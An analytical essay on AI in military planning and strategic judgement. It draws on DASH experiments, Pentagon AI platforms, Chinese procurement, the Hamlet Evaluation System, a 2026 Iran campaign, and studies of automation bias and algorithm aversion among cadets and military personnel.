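The 97 per cent figure is for the best tool only. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the tool's developers had already put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for the software. This was, in effect, part of the planning. People and software started from the same 20 or so pages of briefing material, but people forgot or misremembered some of it under pressure.

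Real headquarters rarely have data in that condition. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied how AI might help with ammunition supply and the daily schedule of air missions. It found that the main obstacle was getting the data, much of which individual units keep in PowerPoint slides and home-made spreadsheets.

The organisers of DASH 3 deliberately gave the human participants problems outside their normal training, with an hour to solve them. Most of the participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The participants also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. Planners with more experience of such problems might have scored much higher than 48 per cent. Still, wars produce unfamiliar problems too, and software that doesn't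 forget details at a critical moment has a real advantage.

The trial left out some of the difficulties of planning. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people added events such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

The 97 per cent score measured whether plans were viable, meaning that they could work with the fuel, forces and time available. It did not measure whether they were worth carrying out. A viable strike on the enemy's ports, for example, could still bring a neutral country into the war.

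In May 2026, the Air Force linked tools for three tasks in a follow-up experiment. One captain said the team could do five or six jobs in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken without the tools. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that the analysis was still under way, so no accuracy figure had been published.

Accuracy matters more when tools are linked, because each one builds on the output of the last. If each of the 13 steps were right 97 per cent of the time, and errors were independent and went uncorrected, about 67 per cent of plans would be free of mistakes. A person who checks the result between steps can stop an error from spreading, but checking uses up some of the time the tools save.

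Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a more recent DASH experiment in which the rules of engagement changed during the fight. Ohlund said the Air Force was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These are closer to real planning but harder to score, because two competent officers can disagree about which plan is better.

### What armed forces are adopting

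The planning aid now available to most US military staff is an ordinary chatbot. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for AI tools, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT Mil, a version of ChatGPT for military staff. Fortune (2026) reports 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million. About a year earlier, according to The War Zone, a senior Pentagon official had said that fewer than 50,000 of its people used any AI in their jobs. In *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, Lopez quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructing everyone to use AI every day.

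GenAI.mil is for unclassified work, such as drafting transport requests or reconciling supply records. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that officials said they did not want to use the platform's models for combat. The platform can still affect operations, because a commander can't carry out a plan that the force can't supply.

The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026 as part of its January 2026 AI strategy. An AI agent is software that carries out a series of steps towards a goal, such as searching a database and then running a simulation, without a person prompting each step. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". MeriTalk lists operational planning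 and predictive targeting among the network's intended uses. Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, are supplying the technology, and the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners.

The Pentagon says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders make every decision. But the software influences those decisions, as a ranked target list does, because it selects which events to turn into options. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), a Pentagon intelligence security official from outside the programme said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge. Offices across the department are building their own agents, and the official thought that governing them all would be nearly impossible.

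Thunderforge works on a larger scale. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, gave Scale AI a contract for it in March 2025, with Anduril and Microsoft also supplying technology. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025), the Pentagon wanted software to summarise planning material, draft plans and orders, wargame courses of action and compare their risks. The Pacific and European commands were to use it first, for work such as designing campaigns and allocating resources across a whole theatre.

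Planners can also use Thunderforge to criticise their plans. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* describes several agents examining a plan from the viewpoint of different military domains and looking for weaknesses the planners missed. The Pacific command tried some of these tools in an exercise in June 2025. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) of Scale AI describe a future version that would run thousands of simulations overnight. Conventional war plans, they say, take two years to write and are often out of date by the time they are printed.

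Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) traces the figure in Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* to an unnamed defence research organisation's tests of mission analysis, the first stage of planning. The teams that used AI reportedly did work at least as good as the control groups'. This result needs support from a published study because the company promoting it sells the system. The 36% figure is also much lower than the DASH figures. If the same saving applied to every stage, the division staff that needs two days for a full plan would need about 31 hours.

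Staffs are also trying out AI on real orders. In November 2025, US Space Command used three AI tools to help prepare its 2026 campaign order. *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) reports that staff supplied the doctrine and reference documents and then checked the tools' output.

### What China wants from planning software

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want similar systems. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA sought software to predict unrest and political tension from news and social media, as well as help with allocating resources and setting military objectives. At least one request was for a planning aid for operational commanders responding to major events. The Emerging Technology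 Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* cites a request for a system that would use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to command groups of uncrewed vehicles.

Like the Pentagon, the PLA wants faster and more precise operations. Probasco and colleagues find that it also wants AI to make up for what it sees as weaknesses in its own officers. According to The Decoder, the researchers write that China's leaders do not trust their chain of command and hope AI can compensate for the PLA's limited combat experience. An experienced staff can treat a machine's plan as a draft and look for its flaws, but a staff that uses AI because its officers lack experience will have more trouble doing so.

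FPRI (2025), a US foreign policy think tank, adds that political censorship could affect the training data. If officers leave bad news out of the reports used to train planning tools, the tools may overestimate China's chances in a war over Taiwan. This is plausible, but FPRI infers it from how the Chinese system works and does not show it happening in a particular tool. The procurement requests are also limited evidence, because most were for small projects, often lasting three to six months, and a request shows what a military wants rather than what it has.

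### How many planners does a headquarters need?

If software can do hours of staff work in minutes, a headquarters might need fewer people. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that the US staff system, which dates to Napoleon, is too slow for modern war and easy for China to disrupt. It recommends smaller staffs supported by AI agents. A companion article in Defense One, *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025), adds that headquarters have grown with every new kind of information they handle, and now spend much of their effort coordinating themselves.

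A smaller headquarters would also be harder to destroy. It needs fewer vehicles, gives off fewer radio signals, and can move before drones or long-range missiles find it. An October 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, presents this as a major attraction. It proposes making the largest cuts among the people who collect data and prepare briefings, and keeping the experienced officers who can challenge an analysis. It points out that US commanders often leave briefings without the knowledge they need, because the staff have presented data without working out what it means.

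The main objection is that people come to understand an analysis partly by producing it. An officer who has spent a day working out where the ferries go will know that the mining plan depends on their staying in port. An officer who receives the finished plan has to find that assumption, and is less likely to look for it if the plan is well written. The War on the Rocks article acknowledges this danger and says it may grow as models become more persuasive.

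*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked Donovan, a Scale AI product running OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a plan early on. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed the problem only thirty minutes into the game, and even then one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

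In another exercise that month, students wrote policy proposals for responding to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor the software mentioned Taiwan, an omission the facilitator considered important. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason well about unprecedented situations, and they oppose reorganising staffs around AI agents for now. Two exercises are too few to support the broader claim, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. GPT-4o was already more than a year old at the time, and models have improved greatly since. The wargame is better evidence about people, because the participants had the expertise to find the error and still took half an hour.

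The other objection is that a smaller staff would struggle if the software stopped working. An enemy will try to cut networks and feed false data into the ones that survive. Suppose the army used software to cut a division's planning cell from nine people to three. If the network then failed, a plan that would take nine people two days would take the three six days, even if the work divided neatly and they were still in practice. A large staff also has spare people. If a missile kills the head of the intelligence section, someone else in the section probably knows the job.

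Supporters of smaller staffs can reasonably reply that a large headquarters is more likely to attract a missile, and that extra planners may not catch a bad assumption because people in a hurry copy one another's mistakes. But the proposal in War on the Rocks depends on keeping experienced officers, who learned their trade partly by doing the routine work that the software would take over. An army could run a small, expert staff for some years with people it trained under the old system before finding out whether it could replace them.

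An article in War on the Rocks recommends that the Pentagon test the idea in one headquarters first. The DASH results cannot settle the question, because the data was clean and the tools stayed connected. A more useful trial would give a small staff a plausible plan containing a false assumption, and later cut the network.

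## What does strategic judgement require beyond good predictions?

Planning software can't rank courses of action until someone decides how much each aim matters. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) base their theory of military AI on such decisions. They define prediction as filling in missing information about the future (will the ships sail tonight?) or the present (is that vessel the ammunition ship?), and judgement as deciding what matters. They argue that as AI makes prediction easier, judgement and good data become more valuable, as do the people who supply them.

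The reasoning comes from economics. Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), a forerunner of the article, gives the example that when bread gets cheaper, people want more butter to go with it. In the same way, if software lets a navy track 1,000 ships a day instead of 20, its officers have many more decisions to make about ships. They must also decide which predictions are worth making and what data to collect for them.

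Armed forces that need more judgement won't necessarily develop it. If AI makes predictions cheap, they could train more officers to question them, or they could just buy more predictions. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to increase the need for coordination and for well-educated staff, including junior staff who understand the politics of a conflict. That expectation is hard to reconcile with the proposals to use AI to shrink headquarters.

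### One forecast, two decisions

Goldfarb and Lindsay define judgement as specifying payoffs, meaning how good or bad each outcome would be. Suppose the ministers who might close the strait have a reliable forecast that, if they start the war, there is a 70 per cent chance the enemy agrees to terms within six weeks and a 30 per cent chance of a long war.

Two groups of ministers agree that a war would have a 70% chance of ending in a quick settlement and a 30% chance of becoming a long war. The first group values a quick settlement at +10, a long war at −10 and staying at peace at 0. It favours war, because the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = +4. The second group uses the same values except for a long war, which it puts at −40. That makes the expected value of war 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so this group prefers peace.

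More generally, if a quick settlement has value S and a long war does harm L, war is worthwhile only when the chance of a settlement exceeds L ÷ (S + L). That threshold is 50 per cent for the first group and 80 per cent for the second. A better model might move the forecast from 70 to 75 per cent, but the two groups would still disagree.

The ministers also have to decide what the model should forecast. "Comes to terms" could mean that the enemy signs a ceasefire, gives up its missiles or changes its government, and each has its own probability.

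### When AI helps

The 2020 essay sorts military tasks by the quality of the data and the difficulty of the judgement.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear aims | Machines have the advantage: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People have the advantage: strategy, command |

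Supplying fuel to patrol boats belongs in the top left of the table. The navy has records of thousands of deliveries, and a commander can state the aim in advance, such as keeping every base above five days' supply at the lowest cost. A program can then forecast demand and order the fuel. If a forecast is wrong, the staff find out within days.

Even this task can become harder. Ammunition records may be scattered across home-made spreadsheets, as the Georgetown researchers found. If the enemy burns a depot and two bases run short, somebody has to decide which boats stay in port, because the five-day rule doesn't settle that.

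Ministers deciding whether to start a war lack good data and face a difficult judgement. Suppose historians found five comparable blockades, three of which forced a settlement. The success rate would be 60 per cent, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. With 3,000 successes in 5,000 fuel deliveries, the rate would be the same but the interval would be about 59 to 61 per cent. Ministers on both sides of the argument could find support in the blockade data, and a faster computer would not provide more historical blockades to study. Analysts could add sieges, sanctions or simulated wars, but they would then have to judge how closely each one resembles the war being considered.

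Feedback is poor too. Once a government has gone to war, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had stayed at peace.

### Clausewitz and the enemy who changes the problem

In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz doubted that any model could guide a commander through a war. Reports arrive late or contradict one another, and simple things go wrong, which he called friction. A commander therefore needs both what he called *coup d'œil*, the ability to quickly see a truth that most people would miss or find only after long study, and the determination to act on it.

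In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) stress that officers develop this ability through education and practice, although talent plays a part. They worry that officers who routinely defer to software will get less practice.

*Coup d'œil* seems a lot like pattern recognition, which machine learning is good at. A trained model may well find the weak point in an enemy's line faster than a general can. But Clausewitz also expected leaders to work out what kind of war they were entering and to keep the fighting tied to its political purpose. Past data is a weaker guide for these judgements, partly because wars are rare.

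Strategic judgement must also account for an enemy who adapts. If a model's correct predictions keep helping to destroy an enemy's supply ships, the enemy will move the ammunition by rail or hide it on ferries, and the model's training data will no longer match the enemy's behaviour. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever adversary facing an AI-enabled force to change the problem that the AI is good at solving. The adversary might also spread disinformation, present morally difficult targets or try to split an alliance. They therefore think AI might make wars longer and less decisive, whereas many commentators expected it to make them faster.

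People on the same side also disagree about aims. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes how, under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser says whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser says whether it would be wise, given its political and strategic effects. Training a model to answer the policy adviser's question would be hard, because developers would have to label past strikes as right or wrong, and allies may never have agreed on what those strikes were for.

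Prediction and judgement are harder to separate than Goldfarb and Lindsay's scheme suggests. *Predictions at war* argues that leaders use predictions to form their goals as well as to choose between policies. In its case study, a leader mainly wanted to prevent a bad outcome, so the goal kept shifting as conditions got worse. Similarly, a forecast of easy victory could tempt a government to adopt a more ambitious war aim. If software produced that forecast, it could change the government's judgement even though nobody had delegated that judgement to it.

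### The Hamlet Evaluation System

In Vietnam, the United States wanted a South Vietnamese government that villagers would support and that could survive. Nobody could measure that directly. From 1967, under the Hamlet Evaluation System, American advisers rated thousands of hamlets every month on 18 indicators of security and development, and a computer in Saigon compiled the results. The grades ran from A, the most secure, to E, with V for hamlets under communist control.

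In January 1968, officials reported that about two-thirds of South Vietnam's population lived in relatively secure places. At the end of that month, communist forces attacked more than 100 towns and cities in the Tet Offensive. The reported share had passed 90 per cent by the early 1970s, but South Vietnam fell in 1975.

The grades may have been accurate about the hamlets. The final defeat came from a conventional invasion with tanks, which nobody could have predicted from a survey of village security. The mistake was to treat the share of secure hamlets as a measure of progress towards winning the war. Using the grades this way also gave people a reason to distort them, since an adviser whose superiors wanted progress would hesitate to mark a hamlet down. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

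A later version of the system came closer to modern decision support. Advisers answered detailed questions, an algorithm combined the answers into a security score, and planners used the scores in deciding where to bomb. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin compared almost identical hamlets whose scores fell on either side of a rounding threshold, so that one received a worse grade and more bombing. The bombing increased communist activity and weakened local government, which means the scores were helping to direct air strikes that reduced the security they were meant to measure.

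### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, reports that American forces had struck more than 11,000 targets by 28 March. The American total passed 13,000 before a ceasefire ended the 38-day campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said the war was on or ahead of plan when he announced the 10,000th target (Israel National News, *CENTCOM chief*).

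The aims were harder to establish than the count. In April, the White House's *President Trump's Clear and Unchanging Objectives Drive Decisive Success Against Iranian Regime* (2026) collected a month of officials' statements to show that the aims had stayed the same. Nearly every list of aims includes Iran's missiles, and most include its navy. But on 2 March, President Trump also named nuclear weapons and Iran's support for armed groups abroad, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio named only missiles and the navy. Vice President JD Vance said that day that the primary objective was to prevent a nuclear bomb. By 30 March, Rubio's list began with Iran's air force, which Trump had not named on 2 March. A planner could not have worked out from these statements how much weight to give each aim.

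Iran then changed the problem by largely closing the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20 per cent of the world's oil. Salina Post (2026) reported that reopening the strait was not among Trump's original objectives because it was open when the war began. By April, according to Axios' *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes* (2026), Trump had made reopening it a condition for ending the fighting.

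The table compares the White House's claims in *Peace Through Strength* (2026), published when the ceasefire began, with later accounts in O'Connor (2026), Newsweek's analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Gulf News' *Trump says Iran regime change 'probably doable', but what is his endgame?* and CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

| Aim | US government's account in April | Situation in late 2026 |
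|---|---|---|
| Destroy missiles and drones | Strikes on more than 450 ballistic-missile and about 800 drone targets | Iran was still attacking US forces in the region |
| Destroy the navy | 150 warships and every submarine gone, with 97% of naval mines | Attacks on at least 19 vessels in or near the strait, 1–27 November |
| Prevent a nuclear weapon | No category for nuclear sites in the list of targets | Trump still gave this as the aim |
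| Reopen the strait | Iran had agreed to do so | Iran said it would stay closed until the US met seven conditions; the White House said shipping lanes were open |

The figure for mines resembles a hamlet grade. If Iran had started with 5,000 mines (an invented number), destroying 97 per cent would leave 150. A shipping company deciding whether to send a tanker through the strait wants to know whether any of those 150 are in the tanker's path, which the percentage doesn't show.

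In July, the United States bombed the area around the strait for two weeks. O'Connor writes that Cooper then told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. In the original report, Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), sources said that Cooper meant only the two-week campaign, and that 20 per cent of the targets designated for the main war remained unstruck. Cooper advised that there was no point in continuing the limited bombing unless Trump was willing to return to major combat. Trump paused the strikes.

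The stated endgame has kept changing. White House officials originally described a campaign of four to six weeks. In mid-July, before that pause, Trump said of the objectives, "I think they're completed now", in an interview rebroadcast by the public radio station KTTZ (2026). In late November, he said that regime change had never been a criterion. By early December, his position was that the US naval blockade was enough and that the war could end without a deal.

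### How much of this was about AI?

Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Newsweek that armed forces use AI targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable military targets as possible. He said these systems don't address whether hitting more targets faster leads to victory, and that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He added that a focus on the number of targets struck had crowded out the strategic thinking needed for a meaningful victory.

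The point about the systems is well supported, because Maven's target rankings don't estimate whether tanker owners will return to the strait. The point about leaders is harder to establish. Officials publicised the strike counts, but they would have had good reasons to do that whatever they privately believed. Cooper's advice in July suggests that at least one senior commander understood that more bombing would not settle the matter.

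Much of the trouble was political. Analysts cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed to a lack of American clarity about goals, and targeting software did not cause those goals to vary from speech to speech. The pattern is also older than the technology. O'Connor notes that the United States had overwhelming firepower and shifting objectives in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, treats Iran as another case in which strategic air power failed, this time with AI assisting it. The war fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's forecast of long, inconclusive AI-enabled conflicts, but this is weak evidence for their theory because so many wars without AI have ended the same way.

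AI may have mattered more before the war than during it. *Iran is ending the dream of remote-controlled war*, a commentary on the Singaporean news site CNA, says American planners had long assumed that defeating Iran would require ground troops and cost American lives. It suggests that detailed AI-generated target packages could have made a war look quick and low-risk to decision-makers. Accurate predictions about targets would then have encouraged a bad prediction about the war as a whole. This is the most worrying possibility for anyone who thinks keeping a human in charge is enough, but it is conjecture. Testing it would require records of what Trump and his advisers saw before 28 February, and how it changed their minds.

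### The case that AI would improve strategy

Human strategic judgement is also flawed. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) assessed about 2,000 national security officials and found that their intuitions were "overwhelmingly overconfident". In the example of the two groups of ministers, even the cautious group will go to war if advisers report a 90 per cent chance of a quick settlement when the true chance is 70 per cent. Software that recorded officials' forecasts and scored them against events could help to correct overconfidence, but officials would have to state their uncertainty in numbers, which they rarely do.

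People in groups also hide their doubts to avoid conflict with each other. The psychologist Irving Janis called this groupthink and used it to explain how President Kennedy's advisers came to support the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Exhaustion and overload cause other errors. In 1988, the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

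Military staff could use a language model to argue the enemy's case, list the assumptions behind each plan or suggest options that nobody in the room had considered, because it has no career to risk by disagreeing with a general. Before closing the strait, for instance, ministers could ask it how the enemy might still win after losing its navy.

Asking that about Iran in January 2026 would very likely have produced the answer "close the Strait of Hormuz", a danger that analysts had discussed for decades. The difficulty was giving that answer enough weight. A machine could keep listing an awkward possibility after a junior officer would have stopped raising it, but leaders could ignore the machine too.

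Software can also narrow a debate. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which officers who rely on similar systems lose the variety of viewpoints they need to recognise deception or surprise. The Army War College exercise is a small example of a shared omission, since Taiwan appeared in neither the students' work nor the model's output. A headquarters could reduce the risk by using several models and by having officers write down their own view first. Researchers have separately used simulations to test how well current models reason about an opponent in a crisis.

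Goldfarb and Lindsay's account is also out of date in one respect. They wrote when AI mostly meant statistical prediction, and they thought it could offer little help with political preferences and moral values. A language model can now draft a set of war aims, identify two that conflict and produce arguments for valuing a long war at −40 rather than −10. It may do this better than a tired minister. Their remaining case for human judgement is partly about who has the authority to decide. The minister's own country will suffer the consequences of a long war, and its citizens can hold the minister to account for risking one, so the minister should choose the number even if the model produces better arguments.

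AI could make that choice more explicit. Before seeing any forecast, ministers could record what would count as success, how bad a long war would be and what evidence would make them stop. Software could then compare events with those answers every week. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk depends more on whether anyone checks the answer afterwards than on whether a person or a machine gave it. In the Iran war, such a check would have shown the number of tankers getting safely through the strait alongside the number of targets struck.

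## Do officers trust machine advice too much, or too little?

Officers sometimes trust machine advice too much and sometimes too little. In the few experiments on military personnel, participants were more often reluctant to use a machine's advice than eager to follow it. But those experiments used simulated tasks. Some of the best-known evidence of too much trust comes from a real war, in which crews relied on an air-defence system that shot down friendly aircraft.

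Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission when they act on its wrong advice. In the war over the strait, the staff would make an error of omission if the software left the ammunition ship off the commander's list and nobody looked for it. The commander would make an error of commission by approving a strike on a listed ship despite a pilot's report of passengers on deck.

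Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative. It can be just as deadly. If the software correctly labels a ship as a ferry and an officer overrules it on the word of a tired lookout, the passengers may die.

A bad result doesn't prove that anyone was biased. Suppose the software can tell a ferry from a warship 95 per cent of the time, a lookout manages 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the software is right about 83 per cent of the time. An officer with no other information should follow it, and will still be wrong about one time in six. If the enemy then disguises its ships and the software's accuracy drops to 70 per cent, the officer should follow the lookout instead. Trust that changes with a system's reliability at a particular task is called calibrated trust. Calibrating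 it is difficult because the officer may not know that the accuracy has dropped.

### Patriot and the *Vincennes*

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems with very similar functions. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, help the crew identify them, and can fire on their own if the crew selects that mode. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare how the two services used them. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy preferred sailors to make the decisions, and a training manual warned them that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might not be working.

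During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. A Patriot radar later locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, though nobody was hurt. Another battery then shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, counts the three incidents as a quarter of Patriot's 12 engagements in that war.

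The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Patriot had done well in the 1991 Gulf War, and crews trained largely through drills that rewarded quick reactions. According to Breaking Defense, John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

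Blaming only the crews would be unfair. Patriot had already had trouble telling friend from foe in training exercises, and a Pentagon review in 2005 could not explain why nobody had properly fixed the problem. The Army had, in effect, told its crews to trust a system with known faults. A soldier who obeyed might not have been biased at all, because the Army had built the excessive trust into its procedures.

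Writers often present the USS *Vincennes* as the opposite case, in which a crew trusted the machine too little. In 1988 the crew shot down an Iranian airliner after reporting that it was descending when it was climbing. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. The official investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had given the crew accurate data. Some accounts, including one by the Stanley Center, a US policy organisation, instead describe a crew that trusted Aegis too much after it misidentified the airliner, which conflicts with the investigation's findings.

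But the crew may not have been rejecting the machine's advice either. Aegis displayed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a fight. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this.

Ding also describes evidence that Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number, the label that operators use to look up an aircraft. The old number then went to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. If this account is right, crew members who looked up the old number got accurate data about the Navy aircraft, which was descending. They would have trusted the data without knowing that it was for the wrong aircraft.

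### An experiment with 9,000 civilians

We can't learn from accidents how often people trust machines too much or too little, because nobody investigates the thousands of occasions when things go well. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 members of the public in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's.

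After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten timed rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden. They gave an answer and, in most rounds, then received advice and could keep their answer or switch. The instructions described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

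Horowitz and Kahn found that people's reliance on AI rose and then fell as their background in it increased. They measured background by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, people with the least background switched answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the same is true of soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could make them rely on it more before they have learned its limits.

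However, someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well, and the curve includes these cases along with the bad ones. It therefore shows who relied on AI more, but not who relied on it too much. The researchers regard the beginners as averse to AI, yet those with the most background switched even less. The survey also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

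### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The last two rows of the table cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

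| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was "still in testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets switched about half as often as civilians. (The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, but the ratio is similar.) Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions called the adviser well tested, while the description hardly affected civilians. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to either group.

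The cadets were also less likely to follow wrong AI advice. They did so in 20 of 516 rounds, compared with 143 of 1,592 for the civilians, but those totals include rounds in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues modelled only the rounds with wrong advice, the predicted error rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

The figures for algorithm aversion, the researchers' term for not following correct advice, are harder to interpret. The paper describes selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 rounds had an AI adviser. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include nearly all of these, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Cadets who were already right, and so had no reason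 to switch, would then count as rejecting correct advice.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the cadets were harder to mislead, but weak evidence that either group was averse to AI.

It is also unclear why the cadets did better. The researchers say that training appears to help but that they can't prove it, although Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the result as evidence that training works. The two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets knew more about AI, partly because AI tools had become more common by 2025. The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds, the civilians were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing between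 two answers, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The cadets still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

The cadets had to trust a description of each adviser's reliability. The researchers chose right and wrong advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. Trusting a description is sensible when it comes from honest testing, but in a headquarters it may come from the company that sold the software.

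The experiment tested cadets rather than commanders, and only 236 of the 529 whom the course director invited took part. The cadets could check their answers by looking at a wing, which is not possible for most questions a commander has to settle. A staff that asks whether the enemy will move its ammunition by rail, for example, has no guide to compare with the software's answer. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

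### When military personnel discount the machine

A much larger military study found too little trust. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by the law scholar Yahli Shereshevsky and two colleagues, used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

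The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. It is stronger evidence than the West Point experiment in one way, because the decision was about whether to strike rather than about the shape of a wing. But the study compared two sources of advice. If people approved 80 per cent of strikes on a human's advice and 70 per cent on a machine's (invented figures), they would be favouring the human, but they might still be approving too many of both. It is also unclear whether closing the gap improved their decisions, because extra detail that makes people more willing to approve a strike is useful only if the strike is justified.

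Australian officer cadets seem to have ignored machine advice in one experiment. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes how 81 cadets watched short videos of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and decided whether to shoot. Some videos had labels like those an object-recognition program adds, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions.

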